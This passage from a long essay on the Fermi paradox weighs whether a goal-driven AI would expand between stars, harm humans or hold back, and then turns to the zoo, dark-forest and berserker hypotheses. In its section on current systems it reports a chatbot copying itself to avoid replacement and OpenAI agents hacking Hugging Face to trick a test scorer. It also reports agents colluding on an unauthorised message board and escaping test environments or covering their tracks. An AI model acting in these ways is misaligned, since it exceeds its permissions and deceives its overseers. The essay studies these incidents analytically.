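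Even a tiny penalty for each check would stop the AI, though. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, each check halves whatever chance remains, and the AI counts each check as a loss of one millionth of the value of success. The thirteenth check is just worth doing, because it lowers the chance of failure by about 1.2 in a million. The fourteenth lowers it by only 0.6 in a million, so the AI stops after thirteen and has no use for a second planet.

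So Mitchell seems to be right about AI systems with modest tasks and some reason to save effort. But the argument requires only one powerful AI with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, just as the motive premise initially requires only one civilisation that wants to expand. Mitchell, citing the writer Ted Chiang, thinks people have modelled the fanatical AI on large corporations, which pursue shareholder value regardless of the consequences. But large corporations are developing AI, so this explanation isn't very reassuring.

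Whether an AI would expand between stars also depends on how patient it is. Bostrom considered an AI that values resources less the longer it has to wait for them. He argued that expansion would never stop being worthwhile to it, because delay reduces the present value of the resources a future probe would use by the same factor as the value of those it would gain. However, the gains also arrive later than the launch. An AI that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year would value resources that arrive after 42 years, about the time it takes to reach the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light, at roughly two-thirds of what they'd be worth immediately. If it had to wait 10,000 years, as with Tipler's slow probes, it would value them at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of that amount. This AI might well take over the Earth and never send out a slow probe.

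Bostrom also limited his prediction of unlimited growth to an AI with no serious rivals and the technology to expand using few resources. If competitors had already taken the resources within reach, a latecomer might have nothing to gain from expansion. Even an AI without rivals might avoid a technology that could threaten its own stability. Benford's worry about self-copying probes could apply here, since an AI trying to preserve its goal has reason to avoid making copies whose goals might change.

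The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects to the idea of survival as a subgoal. He told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and fail unless the AI maintains them. Such an AI would put its own existence ahead of the tasks we give it, and might refuse work that could make it overheat. Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires, but the second argument requires only that an AI act to protect itself. A chess program defends its king without having a body or caring about the king.

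### Whether trained systems have lasting aims

The chess robot resisted its owner because being unplugged would have made it miss ten years of games. If it wanted only to win the current game, it would have no reason to stop someone from unplugging it after that game ended. People mostly give today's language models tasks that end within minutes or days, and it isn't obvious that training on such tasks produces any aim that outlasts them. Soares's comparison with evolution suggests that an AI may end up with different goals from the ones its developers intended, but those goals could still be short-term, like a taste for honey that an afternoon of eating it satisfies.

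Omohundro gave a reason to expect a machine's goals to become more consistent over time. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on each trip and ending up no better off. An opponent could exploit a machine with preferences like these, so he expected that a machine able to modify itself would remove them and eventually behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value. But Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit it has little to gain from removing every inconsistency. A machine might also make its preferences perfectly consistent without coming to care about the distant future.

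Commercial pressure seems a more likely source of lasting aims. Customers will pay more for an AI that can manage a project for months than for one that needs new instructions every hour, so companies have a reason to build systems that stick to a goal and work around obstacles. Such a system could be dangerous on Earth with far less persistence than the Hart-Tipler conjecture requires. A takeover might need an aim that lasts for a few years, but Hart's settlers take about 2 million years to cross the galaxy, and an AI would have to keep its aim for that long or pass it on to its probes.

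### Trade and restraint

Perhaps the AI would find us useful. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* disputes the claim that a superhuman AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on a price. An AI could talk to us, so it might have more use for us than we have for ants.

Economists can add that trade benefits both sides even if one of them is better at everything, provided that each specialises in what it does comparatively well. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that this holds only under conditions that an AI much more powerful than us would probably not meet. It wouldn't have to pay people if it could force them to work or take what they own. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 dollars a day, but the AI's machines could produce goods worth 1,000 dollars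 with the land and energy the worker lives on. The AI would gain from trading with the worker, but it would gain more by taking the land and energy. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

Restraint is a better objection than trade, because the AI might give up very little by leaving us alone. The Earth receives less than one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, as Armstrong and Sandberg imagined, could leave a gap for us and lose less than a billionth of its energy. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is truly indifferent to us, suggests that the AI could use the energy in the biosphere. But burning every living thing on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet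 receives from the Sun in a day or two.

Even very slight concern for us might therefore be enough for an AI to spare us. Humans care a little about what weaker animals want, and probably spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the same supplement that AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. An AI that didn't care at all would take the last billionth of the available resources as well, unless the effort outweighed the gain.

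An AI would also give up much more by leaving humanity alone at first. An AI that starts on Earth has to use the Earth's factories, mines and power stations before it can build anything around the Sun. During the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for taking Mercury apart, humans could still shut the AI down or build a competitor, so it might attack us to protect itself even if it had no use for our sunlight.

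That is a serious reply, but it gives an AI a clearer reason to disarm us than to kill us. Once an AI had taken control of our weapons and computers, we would pose little danger to it, and leaving us a planet would take few of its resources. An AI that wasn't sure it could keep us disarmed might still prefer to kill us. So the second argument makes a stronger case that we would lose control of our future than that we would all die.

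### Evidence from current systems

Some widely repeated stories about AI wanting to survive leave out the instructions that people gave it. In one test by Apollo Research, a chatbot learned that its operators planned to replace it and copied itself to another server. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told it that nothing mattered except promoting renewable energy. They had also given it a company email that explained how it might copy itself. This is poor evidence for an instinct to survive. It is somewhat better evidence for the second argument, in which an AI protects itself because it has a goal to achieve, but the researchers made it very easy for the chatbot to see that copying itself would serve its goal.

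In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an agent as "hyperfocused" on maximising its score, and reports that the agent was looking for the test's answers.

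METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more detailed account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they found a way to produce the answer codes without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject these codes, so they tried to find out how it worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it.

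This looks much more like the second argument than the first. The agents were trying to get a good score, and they sought information, login details and computing infrastructure that might help. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn from how the scorer reacted, which an agent with a strong instinct for self-preservation would not do. But Bostrom had predicted that software that can easily copy itself might care much more about its goal than about the survival of any one copy. The agents' language is a little more like ours. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm.

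Omohundro distinguished between a robot that wants to win chess games and one that wants a high number in the register that counts its wins. The second robot can stop playing and change the number. OpenAI's agents behaved more like the second robot, since they put great effort into the score and little into the work it was supposed to measure. An AI that wanted only a high score might still seize computers to protect it, but it would have less obvious use for the rest of the galaxy than one that wanted to play as much chess as possible.

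The investigators had limited evidence about motives. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted them to one week of the agents' activity during the two-month episode. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, including a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR's chief scientist called its analysis "very credulous". Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong noted that the investigators also couldn't question the main model involved. The same readers pointed out that the test instructed agents to hack and that, by METR's estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with easier tasks might not have behaved like this.

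Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks. METR wants independent investigators to find out what motives lay behind such incidents and how training produced them.

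However, none of these incidents shows a lasting drive to expand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which is why they were interested in other computers. The message board did let a group pursue an aim for longer than any of its members could, as when the board's founder handed its work on to an agent with a larger budget. But nobody has shown that the group would have kept taking over computers once it had the scores it wanted.

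In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether AI models could copy themselves, not whether they would. It tested them on separate steps, such as renting computers and copying the files that make up a model. The models could do many of these steps, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The tests were simplified, so even a model that passed all of them might fail against real security. Tipler's probes would also have to mine an asteroid and build a rocket, and they would have no computers to rent at their destination.

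## Whether every civilisation would have to hold back

Critics of the motive premise have suggested many reasons why a civilisation might stay at home. Its people might be comfortable, its machines might prefer thinking to expanding, or its government might fear its own probes. Any of these could be true of some civilisation, but restraint explains an empty solar system only if every civilisation able to expand refrains at every stage of its history. Hart found this implausible. Whether he was right depends on whether civilisations decide independently or share a reason to hold back.

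### Hart's Vegans

Hart gave the example of the idea that advanced civilisations care about spiritual contemplation and have no interest in space. He accepted that this might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III, an imaginary planet, chose not to visit the Earth in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC might have been less spiritual and keener on travel, as might those of 598,000 BC, and so on. Even if the Vegans never changed, we would still need to explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Hart concluded that a sociological explanation is sufficient only if it applies "to every race in the Galaxy, and at every time".

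A reason for holding back that applies only to most civilisations isn't enough. When discussing visitors who might have come long ago and left, Hart remarked that a mechanism effective 50 or even 90 per cent of the time could not explain Fact A. If 10,000 civilisations had the opportunity to settle here and 90 per cent declined, about a thousand would still have come.

Hart also doubted that anyone would find a scientific theory that predicts restraint. Such a theory needs evidence, and the only technological species we can study has explored and colonised every part of the globe it could. He wrote that this "is not intended as proof that all extraterrestrials must behave as we have", only as a reason not to expect a theory showing that most of them behave in the opposite way. His argument therefore requires aliens to differ from each other, which is a much weaker assumption than that they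 resemble us.

### The monocultural fallacy

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, thought this was Hart's most underappreciated argument. They used the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that could plausibly fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the galaxy's history. Their examples include the suggestions that aliens wreck their climate, lose themselves in computer simulations or refuse to admit immature species to an interstellar club.

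They also pointed out that a species is not a single culture. Most Europeans had little interest in crossing the Atlantic before the fifteenth century, but groups of them did it twice. Like Tipler, they thought slow communication would make distant colonies ungovernable. An interstellar Napoleon, they wrote, could not hope to control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. A civilisation that spreads therefore becomes many civilisations, each able to decide for itself whether to keep spreading. A civilisation that could travel or communicate faster than light would be the exception, because it might keep a whole galaxy under one government.

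The point about distance applies only to civilisations that have already left home. One that never left could remain a single culture with a single policy. For civilisations that stayed home, the argument relies on the European example, which comes from humans, and whether humans are typical is in dispute. Still, it is easier to believe that other species contain dissenters than that they all share our wish to travel.

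The explanation has fewer cases to cover if only a few spacefaring species have ever arisen. Wright and colleagues answer that supposing this amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. Whether they are right depends on how likely each civilisation is to expand.

### Ten thousand separate decisions

Suppose that the galaxy has had 10,000 other civilisations, that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of ever expanding, and that these chances were independent. Each civilisation stays at home with probability 0.999, so the chance that they all do is

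0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. Restraint that works 99.9 per cent of the time sounds reliable, but with 10,000 civilisations we should still expect about ten to expand. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point about self-destruction, noting that the paradox would remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations annihilated themselves. To get an even chance that nobody expands, each civilisation's chance of expanding would have to be about one in 14,000.

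If each civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of expanding, the chance that all of them stay at home is 37 per cent with 1,000 civilisations and 90 per cent with 100. A galaxy could therefore have several hundred civilisations and no expanders, and few people would call intelligent life rare there. So Wright and colleagues' answer works only if each civilisation is a good deal more likely to expand than 1 in 1,000.

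However, the total has to include civilisations that have died out, since any of them could have expanded before then. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, shows how large it might be. If we set every factor in the Drake equation except the lifetime of a civilisation to its most optimistic value, one new technological species appears each year, and about 10¹⁰ have appeared over the history of the galaxy. If each had a one in a billion chance of expanding, we would again expect ten to have expanded, and the chance that none did would be 0.000045. Crawford himself thinks such optimistic values are wrong.

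More time also means more opportunities to expand. Suppose Hart's Vegans reconsider every thousand years, with a 0.1 per cent chance each time of deciding to expand. Over 10 million years they reconsider 10,000 times, and the chance that they never decide to expand is again 0.000045.

### A common cause

We can multiply these probabilities only if the decisions are independent. Ten thousand households are very unlikely to lose power on the same evening through separate faults, but one broken substation could cut them all off. A shared cause might similarly keep every civilisation at home.

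The table below compares three hypotheses, with prior weights chosen for illustration. To update the weights, we multiply each one by the chance that nobody expands if its hypothesis is true, then divide by the sum of these products, about 0.55.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Chance that nobody expands | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations | 0.50 | 1 | about 0.91 |
| 10,000 civilisations that decide independently | 0.45 | 0.000045 | about 0.00004 |
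| 10,000 civilisations that share a cause of restraint | 0.05 | 1 | about 0.09 |

The lack of expansion almost rules out independent civilisations. But we still think an empty galaxy is ten times as likely as shared restraint, as we did at the start, because both hypotheses predict exactly what we see. If we had given shared restraint and independent civilisations prior probabilities of 0.25 each, the probability of shared restraint would now be about a third. If we had given shared restraint only 0.005, it would now be about 0.01. Hart's argument is therefore very strong against thousands of civilisations that decide for themselves, but against thousands with a common reason to hold back, it is only as strong as our prior grounds for doubting that such a reason exists.

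The common cause also has to be very effective. If it still left each civilisation with a one in 10,000 chance of expanding, the chance that nobody expanded would be 37 per cent, and the final weight of shared restraint would drop from 0.09 to about 0.04.

We also don't know that the chance of expansion is 0.1 per cent. Gerver, the physicist who doubted that anyone would pay for Tipler's probes, thought it could be below 10⁻¹⁰. If he was right, 10,000 civilisations would almost certainly all stay at home even without coordinating. Anyone who thinks he might be right should consider the second hypothesis somewhat less likely and the third somewhat more likely.

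### Physics and economics

The laws of physics could hold every civilisation back, since they are the same everywhere. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) starts from the idea that the most mundane feasible explanation is probably correct, and considers how limits on technology might weaken a civilisation's motives for exploring the galaxy. If technology everywhere stopped improving while interstellar travel was still slow and dangerous, every civilisation would have the same reason to stay at home, even if none of them met.

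Even if interstellar travel required the same resources from every civilisation, some might be willing to commit more than others. If no civilisation had enough resources for the trip, travel would be infeasible, which is one of Hart's physical explanations and does not depend on motives. But a civilisation with an unusually strong motive might still make the trip if it were possible and only required a very large amount of resources.

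Economic limits might also hold every civilisation back. Haqq-Misra and Baum's *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) relies on a limit to growth that every civilisation would share. Wright and colleagues discuss a related proposal by McInnes, the "light cage", in which a growing civilisation collapses or stops growing once the region that supplies its resources would have to expand faster than light.

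Wright and colleagues object that the light cage treats all colonies as one economy that collapses together, when colonies around different stars would be largely independent. They compare settlers to early humans who left Africa. One tribe could exhaust its land and fail while others moved on, so the population as a whole could keep spreading until the habitable land ran out. They estimate that settlers would fill the galaxy in at most a billion years if each colony sent out one ship every 10,000 years, even if established colonies had stopped growing.

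### Convergent ethics

Civilisations might also hold back because intelligent beings everywhere arrive at the same morality. Sagan and Newman's claim that long-lived societies outgrow conquest is one version of this. If settling other star systems were wrong, and every advanced civilisation discovered this and acted on it, they could all hold back without ever being in contact.

Civilisations may not all adopt and follow a morality of restraint. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence leads to any particular goal, and people often do things they believe to be wrong. A shared morality might also favour expansion, as it would if everyone became a total utilitarian of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) imagines planetary systems that disagree about whether to build utopias, contact other galaxies or pursue spiritual aims. In a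 passage that Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes, he wrote that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy".

Civilisations seem more likely to agree on a narrower rule, such as leaving inhabited worlds alone, and this might be enough to explain Fact A. But they could keep the rule and still expand, as with the agreement between species that Tipler imagined.

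### The zoo hypothesis

Perhaps somebody enforces restraint. In 1973 John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, according to which extraterrestrials may be almost everywhere but have set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo" (abstract quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?*, 2024). They might want to study us, or to avoid harming a less developed culture. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, conclude that either the zoo hypothesis is true or technological civilisations are extremely rare.

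They see serious problems with the zoo hypothesis, however. According to Centauri Dreams, they note that civilisations with separate origins would all have to follow the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. A local agreement wouldn't be enough, because stars orbit the galaxy at different rates and the Earth's neighbours keep changing. Crawford now says that the zoo hypothesis itself commits the monocultural fallacy if civilisations are common. Amri Wandel suggests that if aliens hide only from technological societies, they might have to do so for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. But then we would need another explanation for why nobody settled here earlier.

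The first civilisation might have set the rules for everyone else. Thomas Hair calculated in 2011 that it could have had the galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years, and suggested that it could then have guided each newcomer towards a common culture. Forgan replied in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that such influence can't travel faster than light. If the next civilisation develops too far away or too soon, it will have formed its own customs before the first signal arrives. In Forgan's simulations, this repeatedly broke the chain of influence from each civilisation to the next.

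Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, then tested how many separate cultures would form. The model scatters civilisations at random through a ring of the galaxy between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre. It gives each one a random arrival date and lifetime, drawn from bell curves. For each pair it calculates

s² = c²Δt² − (Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between their arrivals, and Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between them in three dimensions. If s² is positive, a signal from the earlier civilisation can reach the later one before it develops. For example, if two civilisations are 30,000 light-years apart and the second arises 50,000 years after the first, it can grow up under the first one's influence. If it arises only 20,000 years later, it can't. The model also requires both to last long enough to communicate.

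The earliest civilisation leads the first group, which includes every civilisation connected to it in this way. The earliest civilisation left over leads a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group. A single group would be a "Galactic Club" that could agree on a zoo from the start, while several groups would be "Galactic Cliques", each with its own rules. Forgan ran the model 30 times for each choice of settings.

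Most settings produced cliques. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, nearly every civilisation formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilisations. Such short-lived civilisations would usually die out before they could influence anyone. Cutting the standard deviation to 1 million years reduced the number of groups to about three when there were more than 1,000 civilisations. In runs with 500 civilisations, a single club required an average lifetime of at least 250,000 years. Forgan concludes, more strictly, that a single club requires all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and arise fairly close together in time. One ancient, long-lived civilisation was not enough to unite the rest.

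In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) cites Forgan's work when reporting that the cultural unity behind the zoo hypothesis looks contrived. Forgan did not think the work ruled out the hypothesis, because Earth might lie in the territory of a clique that avoids contact. The model also tests only whether civilisations hear about the rules before they develop, not whether they obey them. Civilisations that start out independent might also have the rules forced on them later, and Forgan thought that any uniform policy most likely came about by force or political pressure.

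A single powerful civilisation could make agreement unnecessary. According to *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), some objections to the zoo hypothesis lose force if the Earth lies in a zone controlled by one civilisation. But a civilisation that kept everyone else away from the Earth would probably need ships or probes around many stars, and would have to maintain them for as long as the zoo lasted. It would therefore have expanded and kept going, consistent with the motive premise. This version of the zoo hypothesis instead rejects the Hart-Tipler premise that we would have noticed the visitors.

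### Whether anyone can test these explanations

Hart also argued against sociological explanations on the grounds that astronomers should explain a physical fact by physical laws and in ways they can test. Nobody had suggested a way to test the zoo hypothesis, universal self-destruction or any other sociological explanation, so he thought accepting one would mean abandoning science.

Whether the zoo hypothesis is testable depends on how well the aliens are hiding. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) distinguish a version in which aliens deliberately conceal themselves from one in which we have not noticed their small probes. We could test the second by searching the solar system more closely, though a probe that nobody has hidden hardly fits the zoo hypothesis. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu think the first is close to a matter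 of faith, since we can credit advanced aliens with any power they need to stay out of sight. Ćirković mentions an extreme case, Baxter's planetarium hypothesis, in which an advanced civilisation creates an illusion that deceives our astronomers.

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) suggests sending a message to any civilisations watching us, since they might be waiting for us to make contact first. A reply would settle whether we are being watched, but we would learn little from silence, because they might not want to answer.

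Crawford proposes searching the soil of the Moon and planets for microscopic fragments of unusual materials, a test that doesn't depend on the aliens' cooperation. He builds on Arkhipov's suggestion that any civilisation working in space will produce a lot of debris, even if it never leaves its own planetary system. Starlight would push the smallest specks out between the stars, and some would drift into our solar system. Aliens who could hide their ships might be unable to stop this dust from reaching us. The search could help distinguish an empty galaxy from one full of civilisations that hold back, which the lack of visitors cannot do. It would miss civilisations that never work in space.

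A hypothesis is not improbable just because nobody can test it. Someone who gave shared restraint a probability of 0.05 shouldn't reduce that to zero because the idea is hard to check. Hart's objection is a good reason for astronomers to work on other explanations first, but it is not evidence that the galaxy is empty.

If evidence from a single species is too little to support a theory that most civilisations stay at home, it is also too little to support Hart's own premise that some would expand. The absence of aliens from the solar system can't supply the missing evidence, because Hart has to assume the premise before he can conclude anything from that absence. His premise does assume less, since it requires only one civilisation to expand. It would also be easier to confirm, since finding a single alien probe could be enough, although that would also refute Hart's conclusion.

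## Whether expansion implies hostility

If civilisations that spread usually destroy the neighbours they find, all the others have the same reason to hide, so fear could keep every civilisation at home without any agreement between them. But expansion and hostility don't have to go together. The table gives a motive for each combination, and what we would expect Earth's history to look like if civilisations of that kind were common.

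| | Not hostile | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Expands | Peaceful settlers, who want knowledge, room or insurance against disaster. Their colonies or probes would have reached the solar system long before humans evolved, unless they avoid living worlds. | Conquerors, who want everyone's resources or want no rivals. They would probably have taken or stripped the Earth before humans evolved. |
| Stays at home | Quiet neighbours, who are content or cautious. The Earth would have an undisturbed history. | Hidden killers, who fear attack. The Earth would have an undisturbed history until they noticed something that frightened them, and then a sudden end. |

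As far as anyone can tell, visitors have never disturbed the Earth. This is consistent with quiet neighbours, hidden killers who haven't noticed us, or a galaxy with nobody else in it. It counts against both hostile and friendly expanders, because even friendly visitors would probably have left something behind. In *Xenology*, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin points out that the Earth had only primitive single-celled life for two billion years. Visitors who were careless with their rubbish or sewage during that time could have changed everything that evolved afterwards.

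In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, Freitas gives a reason why a civilisation might expand gently. If it cannot ship cargo between the stars, knowledge is the most important thing to bring home, so it might use self-copying machines only to build probes and libraries. Science Frontiers quotes Brin's hope that the silence from other civilisations is like that of a nursery, with older species keeping quiet so as not to disturb the young.

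### Why expanders might fight

Resources are finite, so settlers who keep multiplying will eventually run out of empty stars and can then gain only by taking from each other. Brin expects most of the resulting wars to stay within one planetary system, because war between the stars would take enormous resources. People living in space could bombard a planet's cities with asteroids, which would also kill its native animals. He suggests that such a war might have helped kill the dinosaurs, though he places the idea near the bottom of his list of possibilities.

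A civilisation might also attack because it can't tell what its neighbours intend. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, notes that any fast starship is also a weapon. At a tenth of the speed of light, one tonne of spacecraft carries as much energy as 0.1 gigatonnes of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. At half the speed of light it carries 3.3 gigatonnes, about half the yield of the world's nuclear stockpile. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe only 12 to 24 hours before it hit the Earth. That leaves little time to find out whether the probe is on a scientific mission.

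If an attack is likely eventually, striking first may seem safer. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace.

However, these fears are greatest for a civilisation that has not expanded. One fast projectile could destroy a species that lives on a single planet, but not one with settlements around a hundred stars. Fear therefore better explains why a civilisation would hide and kill others than why it would conquer them. Korhonen accordingly thinks the most threatening civilisation may be one that can send weapons between the stars but can't or won't settle around other stars.

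### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gave its name to the argument that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects and hide from the rest. We can write the decision as a game in which civilisations A and B have found each other and each can strike or wait. A civilisation loses 100 points if it is destroyed and 1 point if it launches a strike. If both strike, each loses 50 on average, because one attack may arrive in time to prevent the other. A's scores are as follows, and B's are the mirror image.

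| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −1 | −50 |

If A is sure that B will wait, it should wait too. But suppose A thinks that B will strike with probability p. Waiting then scores −100p on average, and striking scores −50p − (1 − p). Striking is better if p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. B can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other can, so both may attack even though both would prefer peace. According to Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis called this a "Hobbesian Trap" in 2018. They took their game from the Cold War, and added that it might be premature to conclude that we ought to strike first.

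The 2 per cent threshold assumes that a strike always works and that nobody takes revenge. Korhonen's attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and hope that no other civilisation steps in. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, its chance of suffering a counterattack is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

and if it is only 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 0.34. Suppose a counterattack would destroy A. Striking a peaceful B then scores about −19.5 instead of −1, and with the other scores unchanged, A should strike only if p is above 28 per cent. With 90 per cent confidence the threshold is 41 per cent.

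Korhonen thinks much milder retaliation would also deter attacks, since human states seem unwilling to risk even a tenth of their population. But in this game, a counterattack that took 10 points from A instead of 100 would raise the threshold only to about 5 per cent. A civilisation that believed its survival was at stake might accept that risk. Deterrence therefore works much better if the victim can threaten the attacker's existence.

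Distance makes it harder for a first strike to wipe out a civilisation. With a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy, Korhonen calculates an average separation of about 200 light-years. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target might have hidden habitats or colonies elsewhere. Even a few thousand survivors could repopulate a planet within a couple of thousand years.

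The delay also undermines the score of −50 for A when both sides strike. Any weapons B launched before A's arrived would already be on their way, so if both sides strike at about the same time, both die. A's score then becomes −101, and waiting is better whatever B does. A first strike can protect A only from an attack that B would otherwise launch centuries later.

Detection also causes trouble for the argument. A young civilisation is likely to broadcast before it knows it should hide, as we did. *low profile*, an early mailing-list post, describes a civilisation that knows its first radio signals are spreading at the speed of light and may attract killers. But attackers can't trust the signals they receive. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation might imitate a primitive one to lure its enemies into the open. And killers that look for living planets instead of radio signals would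 have had a very long time to find ours.

A also cannot be sure that it and B are alone. Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten assumed a known set of players. In one of Dam's examples, a neighbour is certain to attack in every later period. If nobody else acts, striking it gives an average of 2.63 periods of survival out of three, and doing nothing gives 1.91. Striking remains better as long as the chance of some unseen party acting is no more than 44.5 per cent. Above that, doing nothing is better under some beliefs about what the unseen party would do. If the contest lasts for 200 later periods, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent, assuming that an unseen helper could make survival almost certain.

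Dam does not conclude that everyone should wait, since an unseen party might also attack a civilisation for waiting. In 2024, Jebari and the philosopher Andrea Asker argued that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, and that something has kept them from attacking us. They concluded that we wouldn't need to strike first. This seems reasonable for neighbours that have long known about us, but less so for one that has only just noticed us.

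Even if the dark forest argument is correct, it gives a civilisation no reason to stay on one planet. Spreading quietly to many systems would make the civilisation much harder to destroy. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that, by their own clocks, dangerous rivals develop very quickly. This vulnerability gives the travellers a motive to hide, but an equal motive to send out machines to destroy potential enemies.

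### Berserkers

According to the berserker hypothesis, self-copying machines roam the galaxy and destroy other civilisations. The name comes from the killing machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. In *Xenology*, Brin describes one version in which a civilisation releases the machines by accident and they make life rare. In a variant he credits to Benford, a paranoid species sends them out deliberately, and they wait for new radio traffic, then home in on it with bombs.

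Brin had discussed these "deadly probes" in a 1983 paper, *The 'Great Silence'*. According to lecture notes on the paper, he thought a good explanation should respect "non-exclusiveness", the principle that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. Deadly probes meet this condition because they enforce conformity themselves. Other civilisations could be common, varied and keen to travel, provided that probes kill them soon after they discover radio. One paranoid species in 10,000 might be enough, since it "need only happen once", as Brin put it in a passage quoted by IFLScience.

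This is a big advantage over the dark forest, which requires nearly every civilisation to be afraid. However, even if their makers never leave home, the berserkers must expand to occupy or watch a great many systems, so they belong with the conquerors in the table. The hypothesis therefore accepts the motive premise and has to explain why we haven't noticed any of the machines.

Our survival is only weak evidence against berserkers that respond to radio. *I Love Lucy*, Brin's example of a broadcast we can't call back, first aired in 1951. A probe at a star d light-years away that set off at a tenth of light speed as soon as the signal arrived would reach us 11d years after the broadcast. By 2026, only probes that started within about 7 light-years could have got here, and very few stars are that close. A probe already in the solar system would have had decades to act, so our survival is stronger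 evidence against those.

Korhonen thinks an ancient hostile civilisation would have put automated sentinels in most star systems, and that it would have been foolish to wait until its victims had technology. This is a good objection if the civilisation wanted to eliminate every possible rival as easily as it could, but a weaker one if it had qualms about killing animals or thought that very few living worlds would ever produce a rival.

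### Machines that eat each other

Self-copying machines might also become hostile to each other by accident, as Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested in another of the 1982 *Physics Today* letters that accompanied Ornstein's piece. They thought that some of Tipler's probes would eventually lose the ability to recognise their own kind and would cannibalise the others, which would be a richer and more accessible source of raw materials than asteroids. The absence of probes would therefore not show that nobody had built them.

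Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators would clear the galaxy. He placed 500 stars at random in a ring around the galactic centre and linked them in a network. He then gave each star a population of ordinary probes, the prey, and a population of predators. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out traffic between stars, they are

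dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP

dP/dt = b_P PR − d_P P

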